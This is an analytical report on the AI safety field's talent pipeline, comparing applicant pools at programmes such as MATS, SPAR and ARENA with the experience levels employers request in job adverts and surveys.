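# Student-heavy applicant pools and the demand for experienced hires in AI safety

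## How people enter AI safety research and who employs them

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of it is technical research: experiments on how language models behave, attempts to work out what happens inside them (interpretability), and tests for dangerous abilities (evaluations). Other people in the field write policy, secure computer systems or run organisations. Newcomers usually enter through short courses and mentored research programmes, and philanthropic funders pay for much of that training.

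Many newcomers to AI safety research are juniors: undergraduates, recent graduates, early PhD students and workers with less than about two years of relevant experience. Many employers say they want experienced hires, people with several years of machine-learning, engineering or research work who can run a project with little supervision. The mismatch looks larger or smaller depending on the employer and what it counts as experience.

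### The employers

The field is small. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* estimates that roughly 1,100 to a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The World Health Organization, for comparison, employs over 8,000. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and concluded that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, so perhaps a few hundred. Nobody keeps a register, and a professor who studies how models fail without calling it safety, or an accountant at a safety nonprofit, could be counted or left out, which helps explain why the first estimate is so wide.

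Job adverts give a rough picture of who is hiring. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) sorts three years of adverts from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit careers adviser. AI companies placed 645 of them, including 253 from Anthropic. Another 440 came from 53 nonprofits, 386 from public institutions and 229 from universities. These four groups account for less than half of the total because Zurek left many organisations, particularly small companies, unsorted. The adverts also exclude posts that employers fill privately.

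Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, run safety teams inside much larger businesses. In Zurek's data, companies asked for research skills in only 37% of their adverts and for information security in 49%. Drawing on interviews from late 2025, MATS, a large research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, reported that the labs separate safety research from implementation, which means building safety measures into products without making them worse in other ways. The labs fill implementation posts mostly from their own engineers, so outsiders have a better chance of being hired for research.

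Nonprofits range in size from a founder with a few colleagues to thirty or more people. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in January 2026 that the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling in size each year and Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling (The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed 215 of the 386 adverts from public institutions. Research came up in 54% of its adverts and policy in 39%, whereas policy was the most common requirement across public institutions as a whole. Most university posts (86%) are for research. Some researchers have no employer and live on grants.

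### The usual route in

In *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, Roman advises applicants with no other experience to try BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR before they apply to MATS. That order is a fair outline of how people enter the field, though people skip steps and no single organization runs the whole path.

BlueDot runs introductory courses. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists them among programmes that are free, funded or cover participants' costs, so the main commitment is time. Participants should finish with a grasp of the field's basic arguments. Kidd's example on The Cognitive Revolution is deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training while holding other aims. An applicant unfamiliar with this idea could do badly with some mentors, the established researchers who supervise fellows' projects.

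Engineers moving into safety work can then get technical practice at ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London. Applicants need Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability, and according to Larkin, ARENA pays for travel, visas, accommodation and meals. It also publishes its curriculum, so people who don't get a place can study the same material on their own. For people with less time, *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists a three-day online hackathon from Apart and a 30-hour project sprint from BlueDot, which both teach the research process on a small scale.

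The next step is a part-time online fellowship such as SPAR, where the aim, according to the *Roadmap*, is to produce a first strong research result. These fellowships are usually unpaid, so in effect participants fund themselves through a job, a student grant or their families. The *Roadmap* puts the chance of getting into SPAR in autumn 2025 at about 20% for someone who applied to three to five projects, compared with about 5% for MATS in summer 2026.

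A full-time fellowship funds a participant to do research under a mentor for a fixed term, usually three to six months. For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, plus housing, meals and travel. LASR Labs in London pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, during which small teams take a project from conception to publication. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley pays $8,400 a month for five months. Donors fund much of this. MATS, for example, thanks Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for keeping its programmes going.

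MATS fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who supports and coaches them without setting their agenda. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium at the end. MATS says it welcomes all levels of experience and requires none in AI safety, but in practice the bar is higher than that suggests. When MATS staff described their selection in 2024, they said picking applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch.

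Fellows who have shown strong research potential can apply for an extension of six to twelve months, which MATS also funds. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for one. MATS now also offers a more senior position, the MATS Residency, which Larkin describes as a post of 6 to 24 months for researchers with their own long-term agenda. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people annually.

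At the last step, an employer takes over paying the candidate. Kidd says that by then a candidate needs a finished piece of work with their name on it, enough skill at coding or at using AI systems, and references from people the employer trusts. Some fellows have all of these and still do not find a job. Roman describes "fellowship hopping", in which people move from one fellowship to another, most of them while applying for jobs. People can also continue by working independently. MATS lists several funders, including Manifund and Coefficient Giving, that will pay individuals to do their own research or develop their skills.

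### Who counts as junior

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) sorts jobs into four bands: entry-level, junior (one to four years of experience), mid-career (five to nine) and senior, which by implication starts at ten. "Junior" on the job board can therefore mean someone with four years of experience, well past the two-year line given above. The label matters to applicants because most of the adverts are for junior and mid-career roles, and few are entry-level.

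Employers may place the same applicant in different experience bands, depending on what they count as experience. Examples include a second-year PhD student who came straight from a first degree and a software engineer with six years in industry who has never worked on safety.

| What the employer counts | Second-year PhD student | Software engineer new to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Any skilled work, including doctoral research | Junior | Mid-career |
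| Only paid work after university | Entry-level | Mid-career |
| Only safety research | Entry-level, or junior if the thesis is on safety | Entry-level |

These counts don't show how much supervision either person needs. The engineer may be able to navigate a lab's huge codebase from the first week but still need someone else to choose the research questions. The student may be able to choose the questions but need help with the codebase. Age is no better a guide, since the median MATS fellow is 27 and the oldest in a recent cohort was 55 or 60, by Kidd's recollection.

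### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

In early 2024, MATS tried to describe what employers wanted without relying on years of experience. Its staff held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 to 120 minutes, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024), which reports the findings, sorts researchers into three types.

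An iterator runs experiments on an existing research agenda, learns from the results and quickly runs more. A connector links theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments that could test them, and so creates new agendas. The paper's examples of connectors include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. An amplifier knows enough of the research to be useful in it but contributes most by managing projects and people. The paper says few people fit one type purely and experienced researchers are the hardest to classify.

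| Type of organisation | What interviewees wanted most, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators, then amplifiers |
| Small technical organisations (under 10 full-time staff) | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations (10 to 30) | Amplifiers, then iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators, then connectors |

The labs had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced iterators with strong machine-learning skills to run them. Small organisations had usually grown up around one connector's idea, so they had little use for a second connector. Their founders could generally do the managing themselves until the organisation reached around 20 staff, when the need for amplifiers became acute. Funders of independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few established directions.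 Universities also put iterators first, though they valued connectors more than labs or small nonprofits did.

Inexperience hurts candidates more in some of these roles than in others. yams and colleagues judged that even inexperienced iterators could contribute a good deal to a team with many experiments to run, although someone hired from outside the field might need six months or more of preparation. Amplifiers could bring management experience from elsewhere. Inexperienced connectors tended to contribute little, because the judgement they need takes years of reading and argument to develop. Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to be connectors, so part of the mismatch in 2024 came from the kind of work newcomers wanted to do, regardless of their age or record.

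The ranking deserves some caution because MATS condensed the interviews into a collective view, so outsiders can't check how many people held each opinion, and it left out governance organisations for lack of data. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. That seems right, so the table is little help in deciding who should found the next organisation. Another reader, from Anthropic's interpretability team, replied that the team's most important vacancy was for managers. MATS answered that each manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so a team can need managers first and still need far more iterators in total. Several interviewees had asked for about 50 iterators, ten amplifiers and one or two connectors.

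These rankings are now out of date. By late 2025 employers still wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experimenting. MATS also found that demand for amplifiers was growing. In January 2026, Kidd predicted that amplifiers would soon be the type most in demand.

### Many applicants, unfilled posts

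*New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews from 2026, reports that positions stay open for months even though organisations receive hundreds of applications for a single role. One organisation counted 670 applications for a special projects post. The field is small and many programmes prepare people to enter it, but people in the field still say that it needs more people.

Kidd's explanation is that the employers he talks to have the money and a clear need, but find that candidates "are not at our bar". In the 2026 interviews, however, one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready to advance immediately, though others complained of people who did poorly when given real work. Not all the disappointed applicants were students. Eighteen of the 25 interviewees were professionals trying to move into the field, with 15 years of experience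 on average, and seven of them had reached a point where carrying on no longer seemed sustainable. Most of the 18 came forward after reading an earlier article by the same authors, which may well have attracted frustrated people, so the proportion is not a reliable estimate for career changers in general. Still, employers who say they are short of experienced people are also rejecting some experienced applicants.

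## Measuring who applies

One possible explanation for so many rejections is that most applicants are students. At one university group that publishes its numbers, about four in five applications come from current students. Undergraduates are a minority of applicants to MATS, but its education data don't show whether students of all kinds are a majority. These figures are for courses and fellowships and may not hold for job applicants.

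### What counts as a student

Suppose 100 people apply to a fellowship. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Applicants | Number | Enrolled now | Bachelor's degree or less | Under two years of paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Master's students straight from a first degree | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Master's students back from six years in industry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
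| PhD students in their third year or later, with a master's | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Recent graduates with a bachelor's | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Software engineers with a bachelor's and six years of work | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Experienced researchers with a doctorate | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **50** | **75** | **60** |

Half of these applicants are students in the ordinary sense. Judging by degrees alone might put the junior share at 75%, because the 25 engineers never went back to university. Judging by paid work puts it at 60%, or 45% if doctoral research counts as experience. Counting only undergraduates as students gives 20%.

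Years of relevant work best indicate how much supervision an applicant will need, which is what concerns employers. Enrolment matters more for scheduling, since a student may only be free in the summer. Highest degree is easy to collect but is a poor proxy for either work experience or enrolment.

Questions about education level are also ambiguous, because a PhD student might give either the doctorate in progress or the master's already finished. In the invented pool, 25% of applicants are at doctoral level if unfinished doctorates count and 10% if they don't. A programme could therefore cut its count of doctoral applicants by more than half by rewording one question on the form.

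### Applications to MATS

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* has the longest run of admissions figures, covering five cohorts up to summer 2026. The last column below adds up the four education levels.

| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
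| 8.0 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

MATS ran two cohorts a year over this period, so the fairest comparison is with the same season a year earlier. Applications grew by 23% from cohort 6.0 to 8.0, 48% from 7.0 to 9.0 and 52% from 8.0 to 10.0. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast in January 2026, Kidd estimated that applications were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, against roughly 25% a year for the AI safety field as a whole. If applications grew by half each year and the field by a quarter, the number of MATS applicants per person working in the field would rise by about a fifth a year.

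Some of the latest jump is probably due to an easier application. MATS shortened the form for summer 2026 so that most people could finish it in one or two hours, and a shorter form attracts people who would have skipped a long one. MATS had also just started advertising, by sponsoring podcasts and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Duplicate entries explain almost none of the growth, since removing them only lowers the last cohort's total from 2,210 to 2,203. But people who apply to more than one cohort are counted each time, so adding the five totals would overstate the number of individuals.

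The applicant pool became more educated over the first four cohorts, as the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35% and the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28%. The number of bachelor's-level applicants fell from about 520 to 450, while the number of doctoral-level applicants rose from about 240 to 360. Yet according to the commentary beneath the table, the bachelor's share "has grown across cohorts" and the doctoral share has shrunk modestly. The commentary also describes the summer 2026 pool as about twice the size of cohort 7.0, but in the table it is two and a half times as large.

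The education figures for summer 2026 look wrong. They would mean that doctoral-level applicants fell from about 360 to about 180 from one cohort to the next while the whole pool grew by 71%. A quarter of applicants also have no listed education level. The table omits blank answers, which may explain the missing levels, but blanks can't have been common in earlier cohorts, where the shares add up to about 100%.

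The most likely cause is a change in coding. Perhaps the new form, or the script that read it, stopped counting current PhD students as doctoral and left them blank. That would produce both the fall and a gap of about the right size. Other fields did change. MATS took enrolment from an explicit question in summer 2026 and has no enrolment data for cohort 6.0. Gaps are common elsewhere too. The summer 2026 gender table in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers only 1,373 people.

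The true bachelor's share in summer 2026 could be from 35% to 60%, depending on who the missing quarter are. If they resemble everyone else, it is 47%, which would be a rise. So the commentary might be right about the latest cohort, but the table gives no good reason to believe it.

It is also unclear who wrote the commentary. The overview of the whole analysis, MATS (2026), names no author and gives its generation date as 10 May 2026. A note about one data fault ends with the words "Saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI assistant helped with the write-up, though nothing confirms it. The overview also reports several other faults, including a software bug that would have left some columns empty without warning if a check had not caught it. The tables deserve more trust than the commentary, and the data for the first four cohorts deserve more trust than the data for the fifth.

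### Applicants and fellows at MATS

Kidd said in January 2026 that 20% of MATS fellows were undergraduates and about 15% had already finished a PhD. He had earlier described accepted fellows as about half students and half working professionals. By these estimates, a cohort of 120 would have about 24 undergraduates, 36 other students and 60 professionals, though the estimates are round numbers and he made them at different times.

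These figures also describe the people MATS chose. In summer 2026 about 2,200 people applied, mentors considered roughly 600 of them, and about 120 received offers. A fellowship could draw mostly student applicants and still admit mostly professionals, or the reverse.

The education table sets an upper limit on the share of applicants who were undergraduates. Only 2% are listed under "No college", far too few to include all the undergraduates if they make up a fifth of fellows. Most must be listed under the bachelor's degree they are still working towards, alongside people who finished theirs years ago. Undergraduates therefore made up less than 46% of applicants in cohort 6.0 and less than 37% in cohort 9.0, and probably much less.

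Adding master's and PhD students could still push the student share above half. According to the analysis, the share of applicants who are currently enrolled has stayed in "a fairly narrow band" in the cohorts where MATS could measure it. If so, students have not been the main source of growth in applications.

### Courses, bootcamps and university groups

Figures on career stage are scarcer for the steps before MATS. The most complete set comes from Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, in its *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. The group runs introductory fellowships, which are closer to a reading course than to the funded research fellowships described earlier, and it broke down both applications and acceptances for four intakes. Added together, they look like this:

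| Career stage | Applications | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 151 (42%) | 70 (41%) |
| Master's students | 99 (28%) | 52 (31%) |
| PhD students | 36 (10%) | 20 (12%) |
| Non-students | 73 (20%) | 27 (16%) |
| **Total** | **359** | **169** |

Students sent in 80% of the applications and took 84% of the places. More non-students applied than one would expect for a campus group. They sent 38 of the 94 applications to the autumn policy course, perhaps because people could join online. Across both courses, non-students sent 67 of 244 applications in autumn but only 6 of 115 in spring, so either term's figures alone would misrepresent the group's reach.

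Selection made more difference in autumn, when places were scarcer. Undergraduates then sent 35% of the applications and received 29% of the places.

ARENA, the London bootcamp, received about 280 applications for autumn 2025 but describes only the people it selected. Of the 27 who took part, seven were full-time undergraduate or master's students and four were current or recent doctoral students, so at most 41% were students. Six were software engineers, and participants were aged 18 to 53. The number of undergraduates rose from one in the previous round to four, and ARENA says that undergraduates did exceptionally well in selection compared with earlier rounds. With so few people, the increase could easily be due to chance.

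SPAR has grown faster than MATS. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs it, reports 6,000 applications in the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says that many of the additional applications seemed weaker, but that the number of strong ones also rose. Applicants often cited recent AI news as the reason for their interest.

Kairos's figure of 6,000 may count applications rather than people, since SPAR applicants can apply to several projects. Kairos doesn't say which it is counting. In autumn 2025, the most popular project drew 249 applications, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. If every applicant chose four projects and Kairos counted each choice, there would be only 1,500 applicants. Kairos also gives no breakdown by career stage. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* invites everyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals and mentions that many participants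 have no research experience. This suggests that many applicants are junior, but it doesn't show how many are at each career stage.

BlueDot Impact's published totals count people who took its courses: 400 in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. Kidd believed BlueDot's applications were growing by about 370% a year, but he did not expect that pace to last.

The best source on career stage at BlueDot is an old one, Jones (2024), *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, which compares how different groups did on one course but doesn't give each group's share of the intake. Professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average and undergraduates 5.9. PhD students were the most likely to produce a high-quality project (27%), and postdocs and professors were the least likely (6%). Jones planned to favour PhD students and professionals over undergraduates in the next round. That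 change would alter who takes the course even if the same people applied, which is another reason not to infer the applicant pool from a list of participants.

None of this describes people applying for jobs. The 670 applications that one employer, mentioned earlier, received for a single post show that demand for jobs is high, but those applicants could be mostly students or mostly engineers. Adverts record what employers ask for, not who applies. Fellowship figures are a doubtful substitute. A second-year undergraduate can spend a summer at MATS but can't easily take a permanent job, so job pools may well contain fewer students. On the other hand, anyone who finishes a fellowship without an offer will probably apply to many jobs at once. Employers could find out who is applying by asking applicants whether they are enrolled, which degrees they have finished, and how many years of relevant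 work they have done.

### Why so many applicants are juniors

Much of the recruiting happens on campuses. Pathfinder, the Kairos programme that funds and mentors student organisers, grew from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Chin and Rodskog (2026) report in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* that only 37 of the top 100 US universities have an AI safety group, which leaves room for more. They also cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on careers. They were recruiting founders for new groups, so they had a reason to pick that result.

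Campus groups matter less as a source of applicants to more advanced programs. When Kidd ranked the sources of applicants in one MATS round, AI safety student groups came sixth, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, the forum LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. Some of those recommendations may have come from people met through a student group, in which case the ranking understates the groups' influence. ARENA advertises mostly to people who already know something about AI safety, through the 80,000 Hours job board, the field's Slack channels and its own mailing list.

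Students also have less to give up. A summer fellowship fits into a university holiday, whereas a working engineer might have to resign to take one. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes skilled engineers and researchers who can't take a full-time fellowship overseas because they would have to pause their careers or leave their families for months. TARA responded with a 14-week part-time course.

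Applying takes much less commitment than changing career, so a large pool of student applicants can contain a much smaller number who will still be involved in a year. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes Josh's hope that students thought so little about their careers that good arguments about AI risk would redirect many of them. The group, at the University of British Columbia, asked participants about their career intentions after the first and last sessions of its technical course, and the answers went against that hope. At Georgia Tech, only half of the participants in the technical courses were still attending at the end. Of the roughly 40 participants in another scheme there, for learning technical skills quickly, two still work with the Georgia Tech group.

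Many programmes set out to attract beginners. Kairos, for example, announced itself as an organisation for strengthening the "early career talent pipeline". It now thinks the most promising participants in its programmes start to have an impact within about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected, and it is putting more money into university groups as a result. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that the field's main entry routes are fellowships built for entry-level people, which fail mid-career professionals.

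Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in Berkeley in September 2026, was aimed at mid-career and senior people from other fields. Jacob, one of its organisers, reported in *Lateral Workshop applications* that the first cohort drew more than 700 applications, almost a third as many as MATS received for its summer 2026 cohort. Three days away from work is a much smaller commitment than MATS's three months, and Jacob does not say how many of the 700 were experienced. But the organisers were pleased enough with the range and quality of applicants to add places, and they still turned away some they had wanted to accept. Jacob thought most of the applicants who fell short had not yet grasped the field's priorities but could learn them without an inordinate amount of time.

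## Reading what employers ask for

Employers show what they want when they answer surveys, advertise jobs and hire people, and the three don't always match. The head of a small organisation might tell a survey interviewer that two years' experience is plenty, advertise for someone who can lead projects, and then hire a former fellow whom a colleague recommended.

Job adverts are the easiest to count, but some are wish lists, and many jobs are never advertised. Surveys can pick up needs that employers haven't advertised, but respondents can easily ask for more than their budget allows. Hires reflect real decisions, but employers can only choose among the people who apply and accept.

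### Open posts in June 2026

*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) gives the starkest figures. Using adverts collected directly from employers' hiring systems, the project found 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Eleven adverts specified a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four.

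These percentages come from only 69 posts, so 6% is four posts and 46% is 32. Three organisations supplied almost three-quarters of the posts. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) lists 24 from the interpretability company Goodfire, 15 from the Center for AI Safety and 12 from the evaluations group Apollo Research. The UK AI Security Institute had six. Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research are missing because a program can't easily read their careers pages.

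AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) explains how the program classifies a post. The program first checks the title. "Intern", "fellow", "junior" and "graduate" make a post entry-level, and "senior", "staff", "principal", "lead", "head", "director", "chief", "manager" and "founding" make it senior. A post with none of these words in its title is left unspecified. The program then looks in the description for the smallest minimum number of years of experience, ignoring unrelated mentions of years, such as those in visa rules. A post counts as open to early-career applicants if it has an entry-level title or a stated minimum of two years or less.

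Roughly 33 of the 69 posts had neither a senior title nor any sign of being open to beginners. A plain "Research Engineer" post with no stated minimum falls in this group, even if the employer would take a recent graduate. The 6% therefore includes only posts that employers clearly marked as open to beginners. If all 33 were open to them too, the share would be 54%. That is implausible, but the estimate depends heavily on posts that the rules can't classify.

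The 46% figure for senior roles includes chiefs of staff and directors, and the project doesn't publish a separate figure for research posts. "Manager" could also describe someone who has run a small programme for three years. "Staff" is an even less reliable sign of seniority. AI organisations often use "Member of Technical Staff" for technical employees at any level, and the rules, taken literally, would count them all as senior.

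The hiring feed of METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has three entries, the same number as in the Snapshot's count. One is for a Member of Technical Staff. Another is for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience, but METR spells out "eight", so a search for figures like "8+ years" might miss it. The third is a general expression of interest that METR created in January 2023, so at least one of the 69 "open posts" was probably not a vacancy.

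Some of the four accessible posts may be temporary, since "fellow" and "intern" both count as entry-level. Anthropic's Fellows Program, for example, is open to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience" but lasts four months.

The Snapshot also found a nearly identical early-career share on Anthropic's job board and cites this as evidence that the pattern extends across the field. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single company and most of the posts on that board aren't safety work.

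### Comparing the Snapshot with 80,000 Hours

The March 2025 review by 80,000 Hours is less discouraging. Most of the adverts it covered were in the junior and mid-career bands. Those two bands also grew the most as the average number of AI posts rose from 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), published that September, is even more encouraging. It drew responses from 38 leaders of organisations working on AI safety. Several said that people who were talented, or had spent one to three years building a relevant skill, could learn enough about AI from a BlueDot course or a fellowship to be hired. For policy posts, one to three years of general policy experience also seemed to be enough.

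Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how the sources define their categories. The table shows how each source's categories would apply to posts with no marker words in their titles.

| Stated minimum | AIS Hiring Snapshot | 80,000 Hours job board | Leaders' "one to three years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Open to early-career applicants | Junior | Within it |
| 3 years | Not open | Junior | Within it |
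| 4 years | Not open | Junior | Above it |
| 8 years | Not open | Mid-career | Above it |
| 12 years | Not open | Senior | Above it |

The Snapshot's median of four years is at the top of the job board's junior band. The same post can therefore be "junior" on the job board and closed to beginners in the Snapshot without either being wrong. The Snapshot's cutoff is more useful for someone with one year of experience.

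The survey leaves out technical research, the work that many fellowship applicants want to do, so it isn't evidence against a claim that research posts demand more experience. 80,000 Hours also gives no exact figure, only "several" of 38, and it wrote up the answers in a newsletter meant to encourage job hunters. The same leaders said that good chiefs of staff were hard to find, as were people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Two or three years may be enough for an ordinary policy or operations post, but few people that early in their careers could run an organisation for its chief executive.

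Senior posts make up nearly half of the Snapshot but are relatively scarce on the job board. Job titles account for some of the difference, because a "manager" with six years' experience is senior by the Snapshot's rules and mid-career by the board's. The two sources also cover different employers and are 15 months apart.

Another likely reason is that a count on a single day over-represents posts that stay open longer. Suppose an organisation advertises 12 junior and 12 senior posts over a year, and fills each junior post in one month and each senior post in three. On an average day it has one junior and three senior posts open, so a one-day count would show 75% senior posts, even though they make up only half of the year's adverts. Something like this probably happens in AI safety. Interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* described employers who would rather leave a post empty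 than risk hiring the wrong person.

80,000 Hours avoids this problem by counting posts as they go up, but its count has other problems. Its staff choose which posts to list, and they know nonprofits better than companies or governments. They have also become better at finding posts, so the rise from 63 to 105 a month partly reflects better searching.

In both counts, few adverts are aimed at complete beginners. Neither count is good enough to estimate what share of the field's jobs are senior.

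### Leadership posts and research skills

In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, the larger study of 80,000 Hours adverts, Zurek identified 349 leadership roles at 142 organisations by searching titles for words such as "chief", "head", "director" and "founder". Management was among the main skills for 52% of these roles, operations for 36% and policy for 34%. Research was among them for only 8.6%, or about 30 roles. By subtraction, it was a main skill for about 47% of the other 3,305 postings.

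If many of the Snapshot's 32 senior posts are for chiefs and directors, we can't infer much from them about demand for senior researchers. But Zurek's list of titles is narrower. It leaves out principal scientists, staff engineers and probably research leads, all of whom the Snapshot counts as senior. The skill labels also record only the most important requirements, and Zurek warns that many leaders may still need some technical knowledge.

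The study doesn't break down the adverts by seniority. Any of the 3,305 other adverts could be for an intern or for a scientist with 20 years' experience, and the 229 university posts could be for doctoral students or professors. The study is good evidence about which skills employers want, but it can't show whether they prefer experienced people. The number of adverts also isn't the number of jobs, since an employer may repeat an advert for one vacancy or use a single advert to hire several people.

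### Six technical adverts

The adverts are more informative than their titles. Besides METR's two vacancies, the examples here are the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, for people who attack models' safeguards to find weaknesses, and its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for the model transparency team. The other two are OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. Anthropic's advert mentions Claude 4, a 2025 model, so it may be older than the rest.

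| Employer and post | Experience requested | Other evidence of ability |
|---|---|---|
| METR, infrastructure engineer | At least eight years with cloud infrastructure | Expertise in Amazon's cloud services |
| METR, Member of Technical Staff | "Experienced", no number of years | Leading large projects from idea to delivery |
| AI Security Institute, misuse red team | Junior to principal level | Publications at leading conferences or journals, self-directed work |
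| AI Security Institute, model transparency | "A range of experience levels" | A record of good public work; research taste for scientists |
| OpenAI, agent safety | No number of years, no safety background needed | Owning unclear projects from start to finish |
| Anthropic, alignment science | "Significant" engineering experience | Some empirical AI research, some familiarity with safety |

Only METR's infrastructure post requires a minimum number of years of experience. Under the Snapshot's rules, none of these six posts would count as open to early-career applicants, even though the AI Security Institute says it will hire junior people for its misuse team. The Snapshot itself included six posts from the institute. If all of those were open to juniors and none had an entry-level title, reclassifying only them would raise the Snapshot's figure from 6% to 14%.

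"Junior" at the institute doesn't necessarily mean inexperienced. Its ideal candidate for the misuse team has a strong record of published research, which a PhD student might have but a recent graduate from a software job probably would not. However, the institute describes its list of expertise as examples and doesn't expect one applicant to have everything on it. For the transparency post, the pay details are more informative than the general invitation. The institute has five pay levels but expects to hire at the second, worth £85,000 to £95,000, or possibly the third for an exceptional candidate, which seems to rule out the lowest level.

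The salary for METR's research post starts at about $286,000, the same as for the infrastructure post with the eight-year minimum, and goes higher. METR may therefore expect similar experience for both, though research salaries are high across the industry and may simply reflect competition from frontier labs.

In most of these adverts, the main requirement is the ability to work independently. OpenAI is willing to take someone who has never worked on safety if they can handle a vague problem without much direction. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports much the same from hiring managers, who want people who can own and lead work and will accept either years of professional experience or "a few impressive projects". Few people have five or more years in AI safety, so these employers also look for strong work in other fields. BlueDot's account ends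 by recommending its own course, and its example profiles are composites, but the adverts support its main point. Employers whose senior staff are short of time also have an obvious reason to want people who can work independently.

Counting years of experience could therefore miss suitable candidates. An engineer with six years in industry could meet OpenAI's stated requirements with no safety experience, and a student with two strong papers might be a better candidate for the misuse team than an engineer who has never published.

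Written requirements can also overstate the real ones. Five people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* described adverts that combined several of an organisation's unmet needs into one job, and four complained of terms that don't match those used in other industries. METR, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute encourage people who are unsure of their fit to apply anyway. Anthropic also tells candidates for the alignment job that they don't need every required skill or any formal credentials, although on the same page it requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. For another job, training models to be more honest and harmless, Anthropic lists a master's or doctorate "or equivalent experience".

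### Stated requirements and actual hires

Of these employers, Anthropic is the easiest to check for whether its hires match what it asks for, though the source is weak. The *Anthropic London Research Engineering Talent Map*, marketing material from the recruitment firm discovr, used LinkedIn profiles to describe 61 Anthropic research engineers in December 2025. About 46% had a PhD. Nine had come from Google, five from Meta, five from MATS, and four each from OpenAI, Amazon and Stripe.

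This roughly fits Anthropic's adverts. More than half of the engineers had no doctorate, and many came from companies where they could have gained the "significant" engineering experience that Anthropic wants. Five came from MATS, as many as from Meta, so a fellowship can lead directly to a job at a frontier lab. But the figures don't show what those five did before MATS, and Kidd estimates that roughly half of its fellows were already working professionals.

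The report also doesn't give the engineers' years of experience or when they joined. It describes about half of 94 other people as mid-level, but these were candidates discovr thought Anthropic might recruit, not hires.

MATS has supported 446 fellows over four years and says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. In the alumni survey behind *Where do MATS alumni go?*, the share of respondents who reported working at an AI safety organisation ranged from 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort. Some cohorts had only 15 to 18 respondents, and people still involved in the field were more likely to answer. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 alumni mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

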